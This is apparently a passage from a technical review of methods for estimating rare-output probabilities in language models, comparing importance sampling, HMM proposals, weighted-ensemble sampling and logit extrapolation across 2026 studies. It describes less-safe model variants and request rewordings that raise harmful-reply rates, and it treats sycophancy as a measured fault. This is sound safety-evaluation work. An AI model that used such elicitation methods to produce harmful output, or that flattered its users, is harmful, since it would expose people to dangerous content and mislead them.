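Importance sampling was the best approach at every model size, but it was far from precise. On the four-layer model, the random-walk method had a root mean squared log error equivalent to a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. Many estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a three-parameter formula fitted to the reference values. An evaluator who does not know θ cannot make this adjustment. The reference values are also uncertain at the low end, since an output with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

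The independent-token proposal is a very simple tractable distribution, and its loss rose steadily with model size. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. An HMM can represent some interactions, but it has the same problem when the event depends on context that its hidden state does not retain.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also estimate probabilities over random prompts. They use a surrogate language model only to define the distribution of prompts. Their method reaches rare behaviour, such as extremely long replies, by moving through increasingly severe thresholds and multiplying the conditional probabilities. It needs as few as 200 evaluations and no token probabilities from the target model. The result depends on the chosen surrogate, and Eshra and colleagues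 caution that it does not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### How the error measure affects the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted adjustment and propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero:

loss = ∫ (t − θ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from θ to θ̂.

With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. For example, if α is 2 and ε is a thousandth of θ, the loss at zero is about 993. The loss penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor when α is above 1.5, and less when α is below 1.5.

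The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared activation extrapolation with their own activation-based method. When penalties were roughly equal for overestimates and underestimates, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling with too few draws usually underestimates, so it scores better under a symmetric loss than under one suited to an evaluator mainly concerned about missing a danger.

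### Harmful replies to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate θ as defined here, with a fixed prompt and random replies. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

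The proposal distribution is a variant of the target model that produces harmful text more often. Two optional adjustments bring it closer to the target model to keep the weights stable. It can mix in a share of the target model's next-token probabilities at each step, and the target model can take over after a chosen number of tokens. From then on, each token's probability ratio is 1, so the mismatch stops growing.

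Mixing at each token gives much weaker protection than a defensive mixture over whole texts. If the target model's share is a, the ratio is at most 1/a for one token, but the limit rises to 1/aⁿ for n tokens. With a = 0.5, the limit is 32 after five tokens and about a billion after 30. Mixing is therefore far more effective when the target model takes over early.

Angell and colleagues chose the settings on 10% of the requests by minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence from p(x | A) to the proposal. In the earlier notation, this divergence is K plus the logarithm of 1/r(A), where r(A) is the share of the proposal's draws that fall in the event A. They then used one proposal per model for all requests, with 1,000 draws per request. The reference value was a naive estimate from 10,000 draws, and the main error measure was the average log ratio between the two estimates.

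The paper reports that reweighting matched the naive estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example when estimating probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 draws. These factors are the ratios of the sample sizes compared, 10,000 against 1,000 or 500. They do not establish how much reweighting reduces the number of samples needed for a known level of accuracy at θ = 0.0001, because a naive sample of 10,000 then contains only one hit on average, and the relative standard error of its estimate is 100%.

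Leaving out requests with a reference value of zero also distorts the comparison. If θ is 0.0001, 37% of the reference samples contain no hits. The remaining reference values average 0.00016, so even a perfect estimator would appear too low. The evidence is stronger for more common events. At θ = 0.01, the reference has a relative standard error of 10%, and most of the reweighted estimates agreed well with their references.

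The researchers also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 under the most harmful rewording.

The high estimates were checked by naive sampling on 100 requests. With 100 replies each, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% for the original wording to 61% for the rewording with the highest estimate. This confirms that high estimates pointed to real risks, but it provides little evidence about the low ones, some of which are as small as 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that small may be correct, or the proposal may have missed the harmful replies that the target model is most likely to give.

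In a smaller test, Angell and colleagues studied two other faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The reference values again came from 10,000 draws. Reweighting was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size on both models tested, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

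### Adapting the proposal to the event

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate much lower probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, with reference values they could verify independently. Their proposals are copies of the target model that they adapt to an event over many rounds. Each round is meant to make the event more frequent while keeping the importance weights stable. They tested GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

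For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including the computation used to adapt the proposal. On GPT-2, each estimate used 128 draws. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates with this error can distinguish 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶, but not 10⁻⁶ from 3 × 10⁻⁶.

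Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of one draw into two parts:

relative variance = (1 − r(A))/r(A) + χ²/r(A).

The first part of the variance comes from draws that miss the event. The second comes from sampling outcomes within the event in the wrong proportions, as measured by the same χ² between restricted distributions that applies to an HMM's samples. Suppose a proposal hits the event in 20% of its draws and has a χ² of 3. The two parts are then 4 and 15, so most of the variance comes from uneven weights, and a change that raises the hit rate but also increases χ² could easily make the estimate worse.

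A training signal may reward only some of the ways the event can occur, and the texts it misses then get enormous weights when they are drawn. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer a signal that covers the whole event, even if it also rewards many texts outside the event and so wastes draws.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a proposal follows the target model within the event. They drew 50 million replies of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. Each of their 21 tasks combines a prompt with a simple text pattern, such as a profane word or a Chinese character, and the event probabilities are between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. One error measure is K, with the log ratio for each text capped at 50. They estimate K from 250 true samples of the event that the proposal's designers have not seen, so the estimate doesn't rely on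 the proposal's own draws.

No tested method gave accurate results with little compute. Methods that only select a prompt or adjust the model without training stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training on true samples of the event needed about a million runs to match them, and then continued to improve. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work was clearly better.

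In an example from the paper, a model trained with 3.7 million runs had a capped K of 3.1 nats (e^K = 22), while a prompt selected using 19,000 runs had 25.1 nats (e^K ≈ 80 billion). The prompt is useless as a proposal for reweighting, even if it produces the event in most of its draws. The trained model needs few draws, but using the 3.7 million training runs as naive draws instead would already give a 10% standard error at θ = 0.000027.

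Xun and colleagues also tested variants like those Angell and colleagues use. Whether these variants worked depended more on the type of behaviour than on its rarity. Letting the target model take over part of each reply greatly reduced K when K was high, which supports that part of Angell and colleagues' method.

### Weighted-ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by drawing every token from the target model. They start with N empty texts, each with a weight of 1/N, and extend them to a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint they sort the unfinished texts into bins by how likely each seems to reach the event. They then give every occupied bin about the same number of texts, copying some and dropping others at random, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that fall in A.

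Suppose there are eight texts with a weight of 0.125 each. At a checkpoint, seven look harmless and one looks like it could lead to the harmful output. After resampling, there are four harmless texts with a weight of 0.219 each and four copies of the other text with a weight of 0.031 each. If only one of those copies produces the harmful output, the estimated probability is 0.031. With eight naive draws, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.125.

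Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Bins that group texts with similar chances of reaching the event reduce the variance. The researchers form the bins from a score or from the target model's internal activations, without additional training. They report better efficiency and reliability than naive sampling on safety tasks with small and large models.

The method also avoids several errors that can make importance weights inaccurate. It never divides by a proposal's probability, so a wrong temperature in the scoring program cannot bias the result. The same finished texts can be reused if the definition of harm changes, although bins chosen for the old definition may be inefficient for the new one. The method's weakness is still that the target model has to reach a promising opening without help.

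The evaluator could use an HMM to define the bins, sorting the unfinished texts by the lookahead hₜ. Errors in the HMM would make the sampling less efficient but leave the estimate unbiased, even if the HMM gave zero probability to some continuations in A. No published experiment seems to have tried this combination.

### Logit path extrapolation

Logit path extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, also uses a less safe variant of the target model but does not reweight its samples. It combines the two models' logits at each token:

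combined logits = α × target model + (1 − α) × variant.

The variant generates the text at α = 0 and the target model generates it at α = 1. The evaluator measures the rate of harmful replies at values of α where they are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests to which the model had given no harmful reply in 100 attempts. They split these requests into two groups by whether the model gave at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts. The method separated the groups better than importance sampling, and as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. The score for separation was the chance that a request from the group with harmful replies got a higher estimate than one from the other group. This score measures how well the method ranks requests, but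 estimates that were all ten times too high would get the same score.

The comparison with importance sampling also puts reweighting at a disadvantage, because it used the less safe variant alone as the proposal, without the mixing and takeover that Angell and colleagues use to stabilize the weights.

The method depends on the trend being a straight line, which is an empirical observation and may fail elsewhere. A calculation for replies of a single token shows why. Let p and v be the probabilities under the target model and the variant. The log rate at α is

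log Σ p(x)^α v(x)^(1−α), summed over A, minus the same expression summed over all tokens.

Each of the two expressions is a convex function of α, so their difference can bend either way.

Suppose the variant writes a harmful reply X half the time and the target model writes it once in a million. Both models write another harmful reply, Y, once in 100,000. With 100 replies at each setting, the evaluator can only measure rates down to about 1%, and at those rates almost every harmful reply is X. Extending a straight line through the measured rates gives an estimate of about 3.5 in a million for the target model. The true rate is 11 in a million, but the line would be the same if Y did not exist and the true rate were one in a million. A small importance sample from the variant would also miss Y, but its estimate converges to the correct value as the sample grows.

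### A modified language model compared with an HMM

The two kinds of proposal have different strengths:

| | Modified language model | HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Use of context | Nearly as good as the target model's | Limited by the hidden state |
| Computation per draw | Generation by a language model, plus scoring by the target model | Scoring by the target model, plus a small amount for the HMM |
| Draws that fall in the event | A share r(A), which the evaluator has to measure | All, if a deterministic automaton describes the event |
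| Access to the target model | Usually its parameters | Samples and token probabilities |
| Preparation | For each event or type of harm | Once per target model, plus an automaton for each event |

Drawing from the HMM takes less compute, but this matters little because the target model has to score every text in either case. The HMM's ability to impose the event exactly helps more, but when χ² is large, raising r(A) from 0.1 to 1 reduces the number of draws needed only about tenfold. An HMM's greater mismatch within the event can easily increase that number by a larger factor.

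For the harmful replies that Angell and colleagues studied, a modified language model is clearly a better choice than an HMM. No convenient automaton describes the judge's decision, so the HMM loses its main advantage. The replies also have to be long and coherent, and over 200 tokens even a mismatch of 0.1 nats per token gives an e^K of about 500 million. An HMM is more plausible for a short phrase near the start of a reply. It also suits evaluators who can obtain token probabilities but not the model's parameters, for whom Angell and colleagues say new proposals are still needed.

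An evaluator could also combine the two by multiplying the modified model's next-token probabilities by the HMM's lookahead. Every draw would then contain the phrase, and the words around it would still come from a language model. How well this works is not yet known.

PosteriorBench would be a good test for an HMM because its events are text patterns, which finite automata can describe, and Xun and colleagues have released all one billion replies. Dang and colleagues used two million replies for distillation. If one HMM served all 21 tasks, that number would give about 95,000 replies per task, close to the point at which the low-compute neural methods stopped improving. If all 50 tokens could vary, a mismatch of 0.1 nats per token within the event would give a K of 5 nats, not far from that of the model trained with high compute in the paper's example. A mismatch of 0.7 nats per token would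 give a K of 35 nats, worse than the selected prompt.
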